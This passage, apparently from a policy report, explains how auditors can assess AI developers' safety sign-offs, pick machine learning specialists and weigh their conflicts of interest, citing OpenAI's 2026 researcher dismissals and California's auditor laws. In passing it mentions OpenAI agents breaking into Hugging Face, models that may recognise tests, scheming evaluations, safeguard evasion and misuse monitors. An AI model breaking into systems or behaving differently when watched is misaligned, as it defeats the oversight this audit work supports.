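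The AUASB also suggests redoing calculations with different inputs. If better elicitation increased the model's chance of success per attempt from 6% to 12%, an attacker's chance of at least one success in ten attempts would rise from 46% to about 72% (1 − 0.88¹⁰). A generalist can do this calculation and see how much the conclusion depends on elicitation, but judging whether 12% is realistic requires a specialist.

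The PCAOB also has separate requirements for assumptions that management gave the expert, and for those that depend on what the company intends and is able to do. For example, if the launch executive told the researcher to assume that attackers would give up after a week, the auditor should ask the executive to justify it. If the sign-off assumes that the developer will keep monitoring for misuse, the auditor should check that the monitoring team has staff and a budget.

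To evaluate the experts' method, the auditor can ask what score would have stopped the release and when the experts wrote that limit down. If they chose the limit after they saw the score of 3, the test could hardly have led them to stop the release. A dated document can show when they chose it. A specialist should judge whether the limit was low enough.

Finally, the auditor compares the expert's findings with the other evidence and reads the report for disclaimers. In the PCAOB's example, a valuer's report states that its values do not indicate the fair value of the assets, so it generally cannot support a fair-value figure. Similarly, if testers state that they did not try to get around the model's safeguards, their report cannot support a claim that attackers would fail to do so. The auditor then has to do more work, or set the report aside and look for other evidence. The auditor ordinarily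 also has to do more work after doubting the expert's competence or suspecting that the company influenced the findings.

### The OpenAI dismissals

A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 shows how hard it can be to judge a developer's influence over its experts. Around the start of that month, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the nonprofit METR during its investigation of how OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face in July. Balesni had also worked on the investigation.

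Korbak and Balesni link their dismissals to their contacts with outside evaluators. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers, cites 'significant breach of trust'* (2026) reproduces a post in which Korbak wrote that the only reason OpenAI gave him, orally and without details, was the way he had communicated with METR. He added that talking to METR was his job, and that he believed the real reason was his warnings about losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes Balesni as saying OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organizations. He took this as an accusation of leaking, which he denies.

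Wang gives a different account of her dismissal. According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem*, she wrote that the only reason she received was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked, and that when she opened a sensitive email by mistake, she reported it within minutes.

OpenAI denies that it dismissed any of the three safety researchers for raising safety concerns or speaking out. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a statement in which OpenAI's research leaders wrote that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. They said the breach of trust went beyond what the three had described in their public letter, that OpenAI is extremely forgiving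 of good-faith mistakes, and that it generally keeps employment matters private. KJZZ reports that the company also said the three had violated policies more than once, and that the mishandling of information went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group.

A Wall Street Journal article, which appeared in Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, describes OpenAI's investigation into the source of a leak about the design of its models. OpenAI's security staff examined the researchers' phones and found that some of the researchers had used disappearing messages on the app Signal with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. OpenAI said it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the sole reason for the dismissals. It also said it had no problem with Wang's access to the email account itself. Korbak called disappearing messages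 a basic security practice, and Greenblatt denied being the source of the leak.

An auditor could not tell from these statements who is right. OpenAI might have given different reasons because they were pretexts, or because the three people had broken different rules. Its silence about the details is also hard to interpret. Understanding AI points out that a company that had retaliated would have strong incentives not to admit it, but a company with a good case might also stay silent to protect its secrets or its former employees' privacy. The researchers also have an interest in their account, and may not know everything that OpenAI found.

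Korbak also worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI's agreement with METR in November is some evidence against that, although it doesn't show why the company dismissed him.

The auditor also could not infer that any of OpenAI's safety sign-offs was wrong, because the experts who signed may have been right about the model regardless of what later happened to their colleagues.

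But the auditor could infer that OpenAI's remaining experts may feel more pressure than before. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. This is a secondhand report from one side of the dispute. But such fear could exist even if OpenAI's account is accurate, because staff who don't know what the three did cannot be sure how to avoid the same result.

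An auditor reviewing a later OpenAI sign-off should therefore interview staff without their managers present. If staff say they feel free to object, the auditor would still need other evidence, because the PCAOB does not accept employees' answers alone as enough to show that a control works. The auditor could compare the written objections in review files from before and after October, and check whether staff have the clear written rules on talking to auditors that Korbak wants companies to adopt.

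The PCAOB also requires auditors to do the work needed to resolve conflicts in their evidence. If the dispute was relevant to a sign-off under audit, the auditor could ask OpenAI for the investigation file, the policies in force at the time, and records of how it treated other staff who used Signal for similar purposes. If OpenAI refused, the auditor would have to leave the question of influence open and seek stronger evidence for the sign-off, though the refusal would not prove retaliation.

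## Deciding when to bring in a machine learning specialist and whom to choose

After examining the developer's own experts, an auditor will usually still have questions that reading and counting can't answer. The PCAOB requires auditors of company accounts to decide whether they need specialized skill or knowledge to assess risks, carry out the work or evaluate the results. Only some parts of a safety sign-off will require such expertise, so the auditor should separate those parts from the rest before hiring anyone.

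### Which parts of a sign-off need a specialist

The table divides up the invented bioweapons sign-off, in which the model solved 3 of 50 tasks.

| Question | Who can answer it | What that person does |
|---|---|---|
| Does the conclusion match the test report? | Generalist auditor | Reads both and looks for caveats missing from the conclusion |
| Did the developer run every planned test before release? | Generalist auditor | Compares the dated plan with the logs |
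| Is the safeguard in the file running in the product? | IT auditor | Checks settings and change records on the live system |
| How much could luck have affected the score of 3? | Statistician | Calculates which success rates fit the score |
| Did the testers draw out the model's full ability? | Machine learning evaluator who has run similar tests | Reads the failed attempts and reruns some with better tools or instructions |
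| Do the tasks represent real steps toward a weapon? | Biologist with relevant laboratory experience | Compares each task with what the work requires in practice |
| Could an attacker get around the safeguards? | Security specialist who attacks AI models | Tries to do it |
| Will the model behave in use as it did in the test? | Machine learning researcher who studies this problem | Looks for signs that the model recognized the test, and may conclude that nobody can tell |
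| Is the remaining risk acceptable? | No specialist alone | Explains the risk, so that the auditor can compare it with the limit in the developer's framework |

A statistician can show how much uncertainty a test score leaves. If the model has the same independent chance of success at every task, a score of 3 out of 50 is consistent with success rates from about 1.3% to 16.5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. An attacker who tries one task ten times would then have between a 12% and an 84% chance of at least one success, with the 46% calculated earlier as the central estimate. But the statistician can't tell whether the model really does have the same chance at every task, so someone who understands the model and the biology has to look at why it failed the other 47.

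Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, divide the work in a similar way. They think audits of the model itself need scarce AI safety specialists, whereas ordinary IT and security audit skills transfer well to the systems around it, such as access controls and monitoring. Auditors would rely mainly on interviews and documents to assess governance, such as who can approve a release. Gomez, Buick and colleagues base these judgments on audit standards and earlier research, and did not measure the cost of any audits.

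An auditor might be tempted to do only the cheaper parts of an audit. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, a credit-reporting company. It had risk registers and written incident-handling policies, but it had not patched known weaknesses, and attackers used them in a large data breach in 2017.

### When an auditor can do without one

The AUASB accepts that auditors can sometimes learn enough about another field to manage without an expert. They might learn it by auditing similar companies, taking a course, or talking to auditors who have done similar work. This is less realistic for safety sign-offs, because so few auditors have examined one. A course still helps, mainly by preparing the auditor to ask a specialist better questions.

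The AUASB suggests that auditors deciding whether to use an expert consider how complex and important the matter is, how high the risk is, and what other evidence exists. If the company used its own expert, the auditor should also consider how much control management had over that person. In the invented sign-off, all these factors favor hiring a specialist because the claim about outside users is complex, the conclusion depends on it, and nearly all the evidence comes from the developer's employees.

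For each part of the sign-off, auditors can ask whether they would notice an error that could change the conclusion. If they would not, they need a specialist for that part.

The PCAOB found that larger audit firms sometimes rely on a company's specialist without using one of their own, either because the risk is low or because they employ nobody in the field. Of these reasons, only low risk is a good one, because a firm's staffing has no bearing on whether the sign-off is right.

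It is best to involve a specialist while planning the audit, because a generalist who draws up a table like the one above may leave out a row. For *Going pro?*, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 people who work in or know about AI assurance, the business of checking claims about AI systems, and they report that the expertise a job needs is often unclear at the start.

The AUASB distinguishes talking to an expert to learn about the field from giving an expert the facts of a particular case and asking for advice. Before asking for advice on a case, even informally, the auditor should check the person's competence and objectivity.

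### IT staff or a specialist from another field

It is unclear whether AS 1210's exclusion of IT staff covers machine learning experts. When the PCAOB consulted on its amendments, some commenters asked it to treat people skilled in areas such as artificial intelligence and blockchain as specialists. Another wanted to drop the distinction between fields inside and outside auditing because it was becoming harder to draw. The board kept the distinction and wrote in 2018 that it saw no need "at this time" to treat particular areas of IT as outside auditing.

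This history is the best argument for treating a machine learning expert as IT staff. A model is software, the tests run on the developer's computers, and the board declined to make an exception for AI when commenters asked for one. A second, practical argument is that under AS 1201, the auditor supervises an IT contractor as closely as any other member of the audit team and reviews whether the contractor's results support the conclusions.

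The board's own reasoning supports the other side, because the board expected auditors to keep enough technical knowledge of the IT in a company's information systems to identify risks, design their work and evaluate the evidence. That expectation is reasonable for a payroll system, but few auditors could meet it for a test of whether a model can help build a weapon. The model is also the subject of the audit, not part of the system that produces the company's records.

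ISA 620 doesn't address whether IT is a separate field from accounting and auditing. The AUASB's guidance leaves unclear cases in emerging areas to the auditor's professional judgment, and suggests looking at the education and competence the profession requires of accountants and auditors. By that measure machine learning is a separate field, and treating it as one seems better for any task that involves judging what a model can do or how it will behave.

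The classification matters most for contractors. If a contractor counts as a specialist, the auditor must check the contractor's qualifications and ties to the company, and record who is responsible for evaluating the data, assumptions and methods. If the contractor counts as IT staff, the auditor follows the general rules on supervision, and could spend a lot of time supervising work they don't understand without asking whether the contractor used to work for the developer. The classification matters less for an employee of the audit firm, who has to be independent in either case.

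Neither standard binds someone auditing a safety sign-off, so the auditor can make the AS 1210 checks before hiring a specialist and then supervise the specialist as closely as AS 1201 requires. Combining the standards also avoids a problem when one contractor does both kinds of work, such as confirming that a safeguard is switched on and judging whether it would stop an attacker.

### The PCAOB's three tests of competence

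AS 1210 applies the same three tests to the auditor's specialist as AS 1105 does to the company's specialist: licenses and certificates, experience, and reputation. The auditor also looks into the employer of the auditor's specialist.

There is no license for judging AI safety, but private certificates exist. According to Groves and colleagues, BABL AI and ForHumanity train and certify AI auditors under their own programs, and the International Association of Privacy Professionals offers a certificate in AI governance. Nearly all their interviewees thought certification would be useful, but they disagreed about who should provide it. Such a certificate is some evidence that a person has studied AI auditing, but weak evidence that they can tell when a developer has underestimated a model, unless the examination tested that. For the biologist or the statistician, ordinary academic qualifications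 are better evidence.

Experience is the most useful of the three, provided the auditor asks for details. A candidate should be able to say which models they tested, which part of the work they did themselves, and when they did it. Recent work counts for more because Gomez and colleagues expect findings about models to go out of date quickly as people find new ways around safeguards, and the skills needed to produce those findings probably do too.

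Reputation is harder to use, because in a small field the people who know a candidate's work may be the candidate's friends, former colleagues or rivals. An auditor should ask referees how they know the candidate and for an example of a mistake the candidate found.

The PCAOB regards the reputation of a specialist's employer as a possible sign of qualified staff. But the AUASB points out that an auditor may know an organization well and have no experience of the person it assigns. The auditor should therefore agree with the organization on a named specialist and check that person's record.

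### Substitutes for a license

Published evaluations are the easiest substitute to obtain. A generalist auditor can check whether a candidate's past reports give the number of attempts, describe the elicitation, and state what the test could not show. The auditor can look for results that were unwelcome to whoever paid for the work. If a paper has twenty authors, the auditor needs to ask what the candidate contributed. A lack of publications is weak evidence against a candidate, because developers may have kept the candidate's best work confidential.

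A candidate's record of predictions is better evidence if the candidate wrote each one down before the outcome was known. Suppose two specialists each made ten predictions of the form "outside users will get past this safeguard within a month", and eight of each specialist's predictions came true. The first gave every prediction an 80% chance, and the second gave every one 99%. The Brier score, a common way to grade such predictions, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), and lower scores are better.

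The first specialist scores (8 × 0.2² + 2 × 0.8²) ÷ 10 = 0.16, and the second scores about 0.20. Someone who always said 50% would score 0.25. The second specialist was right as often as the first but was too confident, which is a serious fault in someone advising on a safety sign-off.

Ten predictions are too few to show which of two specialists is the better predictor. A specialist who is right only 60% of the time has about a 17% chance of getting at least eight out of ten right. Predictions also vary in difficulty, so the comparison is fair only if both specialists answered similar questions. Nobody can build a record of predicting catastrophes, so the auditor has to rely on predictions about smaller events.

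The auditor can also set a trial task. The candidate might receive six short test reports, three sound and three with a known flaw, such as allowing one attempt at each task when real attackers could make ten. A candidate who tossed a coin for each report would have a 1 in 64 chance of classifying all six correctly. The auditor should also count false alarms, because a candidate who calls every report flawed will find all three flaws. The candidate should explain each answer, since someone can reject a bad report for the wrong reason.

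A generalist auditor can mark a trial in which candidates look for flaws in a report, because the flaws are already known, but probably can't write one. The auditor could use real reports that their authors later corrected, though a well-read candidate may remember them, or pay a different specialist to insert the flaws. Passing the trial shows only that a candidate can find the kinds of flaws somebody thought to include.

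Finally, an international standard covers the competence of some AI auditors. ISO (2025) published ISO/IEC 42006 in July 2025 for organizations that certify AI management systems, the policies and procedures a company uses to manage its AI. It has separate requirements for generic technical competence, specific technical competence, demonstrating knowledge and experience, and using outside technical experts. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006* (2025) explains that these organizations need specific competence criteria for their staff because the market is new.

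An auditor could borrow the idea of listing generic and specific competence separately. Experience under ISO/IEC 42006 is more relevant to the governance parts of a sign-off than to the technical parts, because the certifiers assess companies against ISO/IEC 42001, a management standard. One auditor whom Groves and colleagues interviewed complained that a company could meet some of the standard's criteria with very little effort or an enormous amount, and "could build a Walmart between the two". Someone may be very good at auditing against that standard without ever having judged a test of a dangerous capability.

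### Why competence in one subfield does not carry over

Established professions have the same problem. The AUASB gives the example of an actuary who specializes in property and casualty insurance but has limited expertise in pensions. An outsider can easily see that property insurance and pensions are separate subjects, but a generalist auditor may not recognize that machine learning researchers have different specialties.

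Much of an evaluator's skill is knowing how a particular kind of test goes wrong. Someone who measures what models can do will look for broken tools, too few attempts, and refusals that the testers recorded as inability. Those habits are of limited help in judging a system that monitors for misuse.

Suppose a monitor catches 95% of misuse and wrongly flags 1% of innocent conversations. If one conversation in 10,000 involves misuse, a million conversations will include 100 cases, of which the monitor will catch 95. It will also flag 9,999 innocent conversations, so fewer than 1% of its alerts will be real, and the staff who read them may stop paying attention. Someone who has run a monitor would ask about false alarms at once, but an expert on capability tests might accept the 95% figure without asking.

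Evaluation methods can also differ greatly between kinds of AI. Groves and colleagues quote a practitioner who said that methods for evaluating agents, which act with some autonomy, are "80% non-overlapping" with those for existing generative models. This is only one person's estimate, but it is a good reason to ask whether a candidate has tested agents. Both kinds of evaluation differ even more from the bias audits of hiring software that New York City requires, where the law prescribes the measure the auditor must use. Someone with years of experience as an "AI auditor" doing such audits can be unqualified to judge a bioweapons test.

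The auditor can list each technical question in the sign-off and write beside it the name of the person who will answer it, with an example of similar work that person has done. If there is no example, the auditor has found a gap in expertise.

The people interviewed for *Going pro?* generally preferred a team of specialists to a generalist. Groves and colleagues add that a team works only if its members can explain their work across disciplines, and that hiring so many people may strain assurance providers. At an interview, the auditor can ask the candidate to explain a past result in plain language and say what would have made it wrong. An auditor who can't follow the answer will also have trouble following the candidate's final report.

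### A questionnaire on objectivity

To assess a specialist's objectivity under AS 1210, the auditor has to look at ties between the company and either the specialist or the specialist's employer, including employment, financial, ownership, business, contractual and family ties, and at any other relevant conflict of interest. The PCAOB mentions questionnaires as one source of information but doesn't supply one. For a safety sign-off, the auditor could ask:

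1. Have you or your employer ever worked for the developer, and are you discussing a job or contract with it now?
2. Do you, your family or your employer have shares, options or other investments in the developer or one of its competitors?
3. What has the developer given you or your employer in the past three years, including fees, grants, computing credits and free access to models? What share of your employer's income was this?
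4. Does any agreement allow the developer to limit what you say, cancel your equity or end your access to its models?
5. Are you related to, living with or close friends with anyone who worked on the sign-off or manages those who did?
6. Did you write, design or advise on any test, safeguard or policy that the sign-off relies on?
7. Have you publicly praised or criticized the developer's safety work, or campaigned for or against the release of its models?
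8. What would you or your employer lose if you concluded that the sign-off was wrong? What would you lose if you concluded that it was right?
9. Is there anything else that a skeptical reader of the audit would want to know?

The last part of question 8 is there because a specialist can be biased against a developer as well as in its favor. A researcher who has spent years warning about a developer may find it hard to accept that one of its models is safe enough.

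The AUASB suggests asking the developer about its ties to the specialist as well. If the developer lists a consulting contract that the specialist left out, the auditor should find out whether the specialist forgot it or hid it. The auditor can also read any contracts between them and the disclosures in the specialist's published reports. If the specialist's employer leaves the question about ties blank, it may still have ties to the developer that it doesn't track.

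A "yes" to one of these questions doesn't automatically rule someone out, and few people who know this field well will answer "no" to all of them. The auditor has to decide whether the tie affects the judgment the specialist will make. A friendship with someone on the developer's biology team matters a great deal if the specialist will review that team's tasks, but much less if they will only check a server's security.

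### Employing, engaging or co-sourcing a specialist

An external audit firm can employ a machine learning specialist or engage one for a single audit. An employee learns how audits work, follows the firm's quality control policies, and is available early in each job, but must also meet the independence requirements in full. Under the US rules that the PCAOB describes, an accounting firm is not independent if it uses an employed specialist who does not meet those requirements. A researcher who forgot about shares they own in the audited company could therefore compromise the whole audit.

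A firm with two or three machine learning employees won't cover every subfield, and those employees may lose touch with new methods if they spend most of their time on audits. An outside specialist can be a closer match for the question, but the AUASB suggests more checking because the firm's quality control does not cover that person. Some firms keep a list of outside specialists they have already screened. The PCAOB allows the partner in charge to use information from that screening, but the partner must still decide whether the specialist is right for the audit.

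The best arrangement for most firms is probably to employ one or two people who understand machine learning broadly and bring in outside specialists for particular questions. The employees can help write those questions and notice when an answer is incomplete. Small firms may not be able to afford this. The PCAOB found that small firms were more likely to rely on the audited company's specialist than to use their own, and for a safety sign-off that would mean accepting the judgment they were supposed to check.

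A developer's internal audit team can employ its own specialists, outsource the whole audit, or co-source it. In a co-sourced audit, the internal team keeps control of the plan and reports to the board, while outside specialists help with particular pieces of work.

In-house specialists can see secret material without sending it outside the company, and they learn how its safety work is done in practice. The developer's own researchers are the obvious candidates, but someone who moves from the safety team to internal audit could end up reviewing a test they designed. Gomez and colleagues recommend a cooling-off period during which such a person does not audit their previous work. Even then, outsiders may doubt that the company can review its own work impartially.

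Outsourcing looks more independent and is quick to set up, but the provider needs access to sensitive material and may not know the developer's technology well. It may also sell consulting or software to the developer, which gives it a reason to keep the developer happy.

Gomez and colleagues favor co-sourcing, with a chief audit executive inside the company who can call on outside specialists. One advantage they see is that internal staff can keep the most sensitive evidence while the outsiders work from checked answers and stated assumptions. This protects secrets but weakens the evidence, because a specialist who sees only the answers may never learn what the insiders left out. A specialist brought in to judge elicitation needs to see the failed attempts directly.

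The arrangement can change as the company grows. Monzo, a British bank, outsourced its whole internal audit function in 2018, later moved to co-sourcing, and had brought most of the work in-house by 2024. A young AI developer could also start by outsourcing, although it would have to work out access to its models much earlier than a bank would.

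## Why specialists without conflicts of interest are scarce

An auditor who sends the objectivity questionnaire to every suitable specialist will probably find few who report no conflicts of interest. Not many people can judge a test of dangerous capabilities, and many of them have worked for a developer, might like to work for one, or need a developer's permission to do their research.

### How many specialists there are

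METR is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. In November 2026 its website listed 25 technical and 7 operations staff, besides its leaders and policy team. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to 14 August 2026.

That is a large increase. Impala's *MODEL EVALUATION AND THREAT RESEARCH INC*, an entry in a directory of nonprofits, lists revenue of $13.6 million and an operating budget of $8.2 million for a year it labels 2025. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) estimates that each of its three main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026. The $71 million may cover several years rather than one.

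More funding doesn't quickly produce more evaluators. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in an undated fundraising post that METR's main constraint was finding excellent researchers and engineers, and that it had to compete for them with AI companies, whose pay was rising steeply. According to its *Careers* page, METR offers base salaries competitive with those companies', but a base salary doesn't include shares, which at a fast-growing developer can be worth more than the salary.

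Other evaluators also look small. Apollo Research, which tests whether models scheme against their developers, became a public benefit corporation in January (Apollo Research, 2026). It is supplying six evaluators over four months for its pilot with OpenAI. The research nonprofit FAR.AI has raised more than $30 million, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*. Longterm Wiki, which is not a very reliable source, reports that the UK government's institute grew from nothing to more than 100 staff in 18 months. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, thinks the European Union's AI Office lacks the capacity to enforce its own safety standards, and funds nonprofits to help it. These figures leave out Transluce, the US government's institute and the commercial testing firms.

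*Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026) gives a rough idea of what specialists without conflicts of interest cost. The institute, AVERI, wanted $13 million to cover 14 staff and two years of operations, or about $460,000 per person per year including overheads. It had raised $7.5 million by January 2026. AVERI works on audit standards and does not plan to carry out audits, so this funding does not add to the specialists auditors can hire.

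The developers are far larger than METR. The FRONTIER Act's heavier review would apply only to companies that have spent at least $10 billion on AI development in three years. METR's $71 million is about 0.7% of that. Offering each of METR's 25 technical staff $2 million a year would cost such a company $50 million, or 1.5% of its yearly AI spending.

Auditors have fewer specialists to choose from than even these headcounts suggest. Only a few people in each organization will know the relevant subfield, and some of them will already have worked on the model. METR's website lists eight reviews, tests and red-teaming exercises that METR published on Anthropic's or OpenAI's work between March and early November 2026. If an auditor asked METR for a second opinion on part of a risk report that METR had already reviewed, METR would be checking its own conclusion.

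### How each conflict could bend a judgment

**Equity from a past job.** People who know how a developer makes safety decisions often learned it by working there, and they may still own shares in the company. Suppose a former employee holds $2 million of shares and receives $50,000 to review a sign-off. If an unfavorable finding delays the release and the shares fall by 5%, she loses $100,000, twice her fee. Past employment can also make someone more critical. Miles Brundage, who founded AVERI, spent seven years at OpenAI and concluded that developers "write their own rules."

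The hope of a future job with a developer can create a conflict of interest. Kahn reports that developers often hire away people who understand both the technology and its governance. A specialist who wants such an offer is unlikely to call a bad test good, but may describe a serious flaw as an area for improvement. The same hope could also make a specialist search harder for flaws, since finding one that everyone else missed is a good way to impress an employer. Even then, the specialist might prefer to report it privately.

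Evaluators disagree about whether to charge for their work. METR does not accept payment for its risk assessments. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) defends charging a fair market price, on the ground that evaluation should become an established industry whose members earn a proper living. Apollo refuses work where the pay depends on the outcome, and refuses separate grants or investments from organizations it evaluates. These rules are sensible, but a company that charges a fixed fee still has a financial interest in being hired again.

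Evaluators depend on developers for access to unreleased models. State Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators say they have to be careful because they want developers to let them back in (*‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*).

Refusing fees from AI companies doesn't free an evaluator from dependence on them. The best evidence comes from METR, which takes no money from AI companies but uses large amounts of free computing on their models. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR acknowledged that its need for strong working relationships with companies had affected both the design of the exercise and smaller judgments along the way. It set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between the companies,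 and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to our core assessment". METR stands by its conclusions, and deserves credit for disclosing this.

An evaluator that also sells other services can have a conflict of interest. In January 2026 Apollo set up a separate team to build safety products, starting with software that monitors AI agents. Apollo's evaluators might be slow to find fault with that software when a developer uses it, and too quick to find fault with a rival's. Separating the teams reduces the problem, but they would still share an owner. Epoch AI's *Support us* page shows how an evaluator can disclose such ties. It lists work for Google DeepMind alongside donations, and says that it may omit engagements worth less than $30,000.

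**Shared donors.** An auditor may hire two specialists for independent opinions and find that the same people fund both. METR thanks the Survival and Flourishing Fund for recommending grants to it, and Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR)* records a 2023 grant through the same fund to SecureBio, which works on biological risks. Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, gives to both METR and AVERI. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research* page records a grant for Apollo's launch. Donors who give to AI safety usually worry about catastrophe, so specialists who rely on them may lean toward alarm. This effect is probably mild for METR, which has many supporters and could get by if it upset any one of them.

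**Public positions.** METR warns in its mission description that humanity could lose control of AI. Apollo Research lists among its directors Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who risked losing his equity in the company so that he could criticize it. METR's technical staff include Ryan Greenblatt, whose Signal messages with OpenAI researchers featured in the October dismissals. None of this shows that either organization would misjudge an OpenAI model, and a director may have no part in a test. But someone who has argued for release can see the score of 3 out of 50 in the invented sign-off as noise, while someone who has argued against it can see an early sign of danger. An auditor who hired METR for an OpenAI audit would want to know whether Greenblatt was on the team.

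### What each remedy costs

The international rules, unlike the PCAOB's, forbid auditors from using a specialist whose objectivity remains too doubtful, so the table shows which remedies those rules still allow.

| Remedy | What it can fix | Under the international rules |
|---|---|---|
| Extra procedures under AS 1210, paragraph .11 | A mild tie, if whoever does the checking has the skill | Not enough if the threat is still too high |
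| Recusal or a cooling-off period | One person's past job, job hopes or shares, though shares must also be sold | Open |
| Pooled or public funding | Dependence on the developer's fees | Open, but dependence on access remains |
| Assignment by a third party | The developer's power to pick a lenient evaluator | Open, though the auditor must still assess the person assigned |
| Academics | Dependence on fees, for people with a university salary | Open, after checking grants, shares and free computing |
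| Government secondment | Fees and, if the government bans them, shares | Open, after checking what the government wants from the developer |

A generalist auditor needs a second specialist to carry out the extra procedures that the PCAOB requires, which roughly doubles the cost. If each specialist would miss a serious flaw 30% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss it only 9% of the time. If they trained at the same developer and share a blind spot, the figure could be close to 30%. The auditor should therefore look for a second specialist whose ties differ from the first's. Agreement about a test between a former employee and a public critic is stronger evidence than agreement between two former employees.

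Large organizations can recuse people more easily than small ones. Apollo excludes anyone with a financial interest in the company it is evaluating, but if an evaluator has only three people who understand biological tests and two own shares in the developer, one person is left and nobody can check their work. Recusal also doesn't remove the organization's own incentive to win another contract.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) recommends cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between developers and auditors. Specialists who wait a year before moving from a developer to an auditor are less attached to their former colleagues, but also less familiar with the newest models. A year's wait after leaving an auditor makes auditing a less attractive job, because specialists can't go straight to the best-paying employers. Banning them from joining only the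 developer they just audited would restrict them much less than banning them from joining any developer, and would still prevent most of the conflicts of interest.

Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, proposes that companies and governments pool money to pay evaluators. Anthropic has endorsed the idea. A pool would stop a developer from rewarding a lenient evaluator with more work, if contributors had no say in who gets paid. METR's experience suggests that it would do little to solve the access problem. To address that problem, more than 200 researchers and evaluators asked developers, in a letter reported by Jefferson Public Radio, to give several evaluation groups the same access as their own safety staff and to rely on evaluators with full editorial control. A group that kept quiet about a flaw would then risk another group reporting it.

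Having a third party assign the evaluator keeps developers from shopping for opinions. If five evaluators each had an independent 20% chance of wrongly passing an unsafe model, a developer that could sound out all five and hire the most favorable would have a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of finding one who would pass it. If a third party picked one of the five at random, the chance of a wrong pass would be 20%. However, a randomly picked evaluator would be less suited to the question unless the draw included only people who know the subfield, and a small subfield may have nobody to draw from.

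Academics and government staff appeal to auditors mainly because they are outside the market for audits. But academics often want to publish, which a developer's secrecy terms may prevent, and teaching can make it hard for them to review a model due for release in two weeks. A secondee from a government institute may already have tested the model, and a government that wants its country's AI industry to succeed is not neutral. Each secondment also takes someone from a public body that may be short of staff.

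An auditor can arrange recusal, a second opinion or a secondment for individual audits, but developers must agree to pooled funding and independent assignment, or legislators must impose them.

### California's two laws

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. They set some rules on conflicts of interest but still let developers choose and pay their auditors.

Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 creates a voluntary official status, the "independent verification organization". The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney gives its effective date as 1 January, but the important deadline comes a year later. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the application requirements, the criteria for designation and the procedures for suspending or removing an organization. At a minimum the agency must consider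 whether an applicant:

- can assess the risks of an AI system and identify the metrics and methods behind its assessment;
- employs or engages people with sufficient technical expertise;
- identifies and manages its conflicts of interest;
- has no operational or management dependence on the party it assesses, and reaches its conclusions free of that party's control.

An organization may accept payment from the developer at reasonable market rates, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the result. This is close to Apollo's policy. The ban on operational dependence could be stricter, depending on how the agency interprets it. An evaluator that relies on a developer for unreleased models and free computing power arguably depends on it operationally, and if the agency took that view, hardly any current evaluator would qualify.

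Applicants must submit the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. Once designated, an organization must report each year on its methods and on changes in its funding that could affect its independence. The agency must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Nobody has to hire one of these organizations. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit done to a standard identified under the law is relevant evidence but does not settle the case.

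Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405 imposes requirements on auditors but does not require any developer to have an audit. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency must open a public registry by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. SB 813 uses this term for an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. The public will be able to report misconduct through the registry.

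A registered auditor may not seek or accept a job with the audited company while working on the audit. It also may not take the audit if it has a financial, business, employment or other tie that "would reasonably be expected to impair" its independence or objectivity. Earlier drafts also barred auditors from working for the company for 12 months before and after the audit. The final digest omits those periods, so a specialist could apparently apply for a job at the company as soon as the audit ends. The general rule on ties might still apply to a specialist who planned this from the start.

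California-licensed accountants and accounting firms are exempt from some of the reporting and independence requirements if they meet certain conditions, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints against them. The accounting profession's rules on experts will therefore still matter when a generalist firm hires a machine learning specialist.

The digest describes the fees and information required of auditors who register, but no test of competence. The California Chamber of Commerce objected to an earlier version of the bill, arguing that a registry without objective standards would promote audits of inconsistent quality and breed distrust, according to Citizen Portal. SB 813 partly addresses this problem because its criteria are due a year before the registry opens, but they will cover only organizations that apply for designation. The Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic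 investor, supported the two bills as complementary measures. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reported an official estimate that running the registry would cost $5 million to $10 million a year under an earlier version of the bill.

California's list of designated organizations will probably come too late to help auditors choose specialists for the first Illinois audits. Yearly audits in Illinois can begin on 1 January 2028, the same day California's criteria are due.

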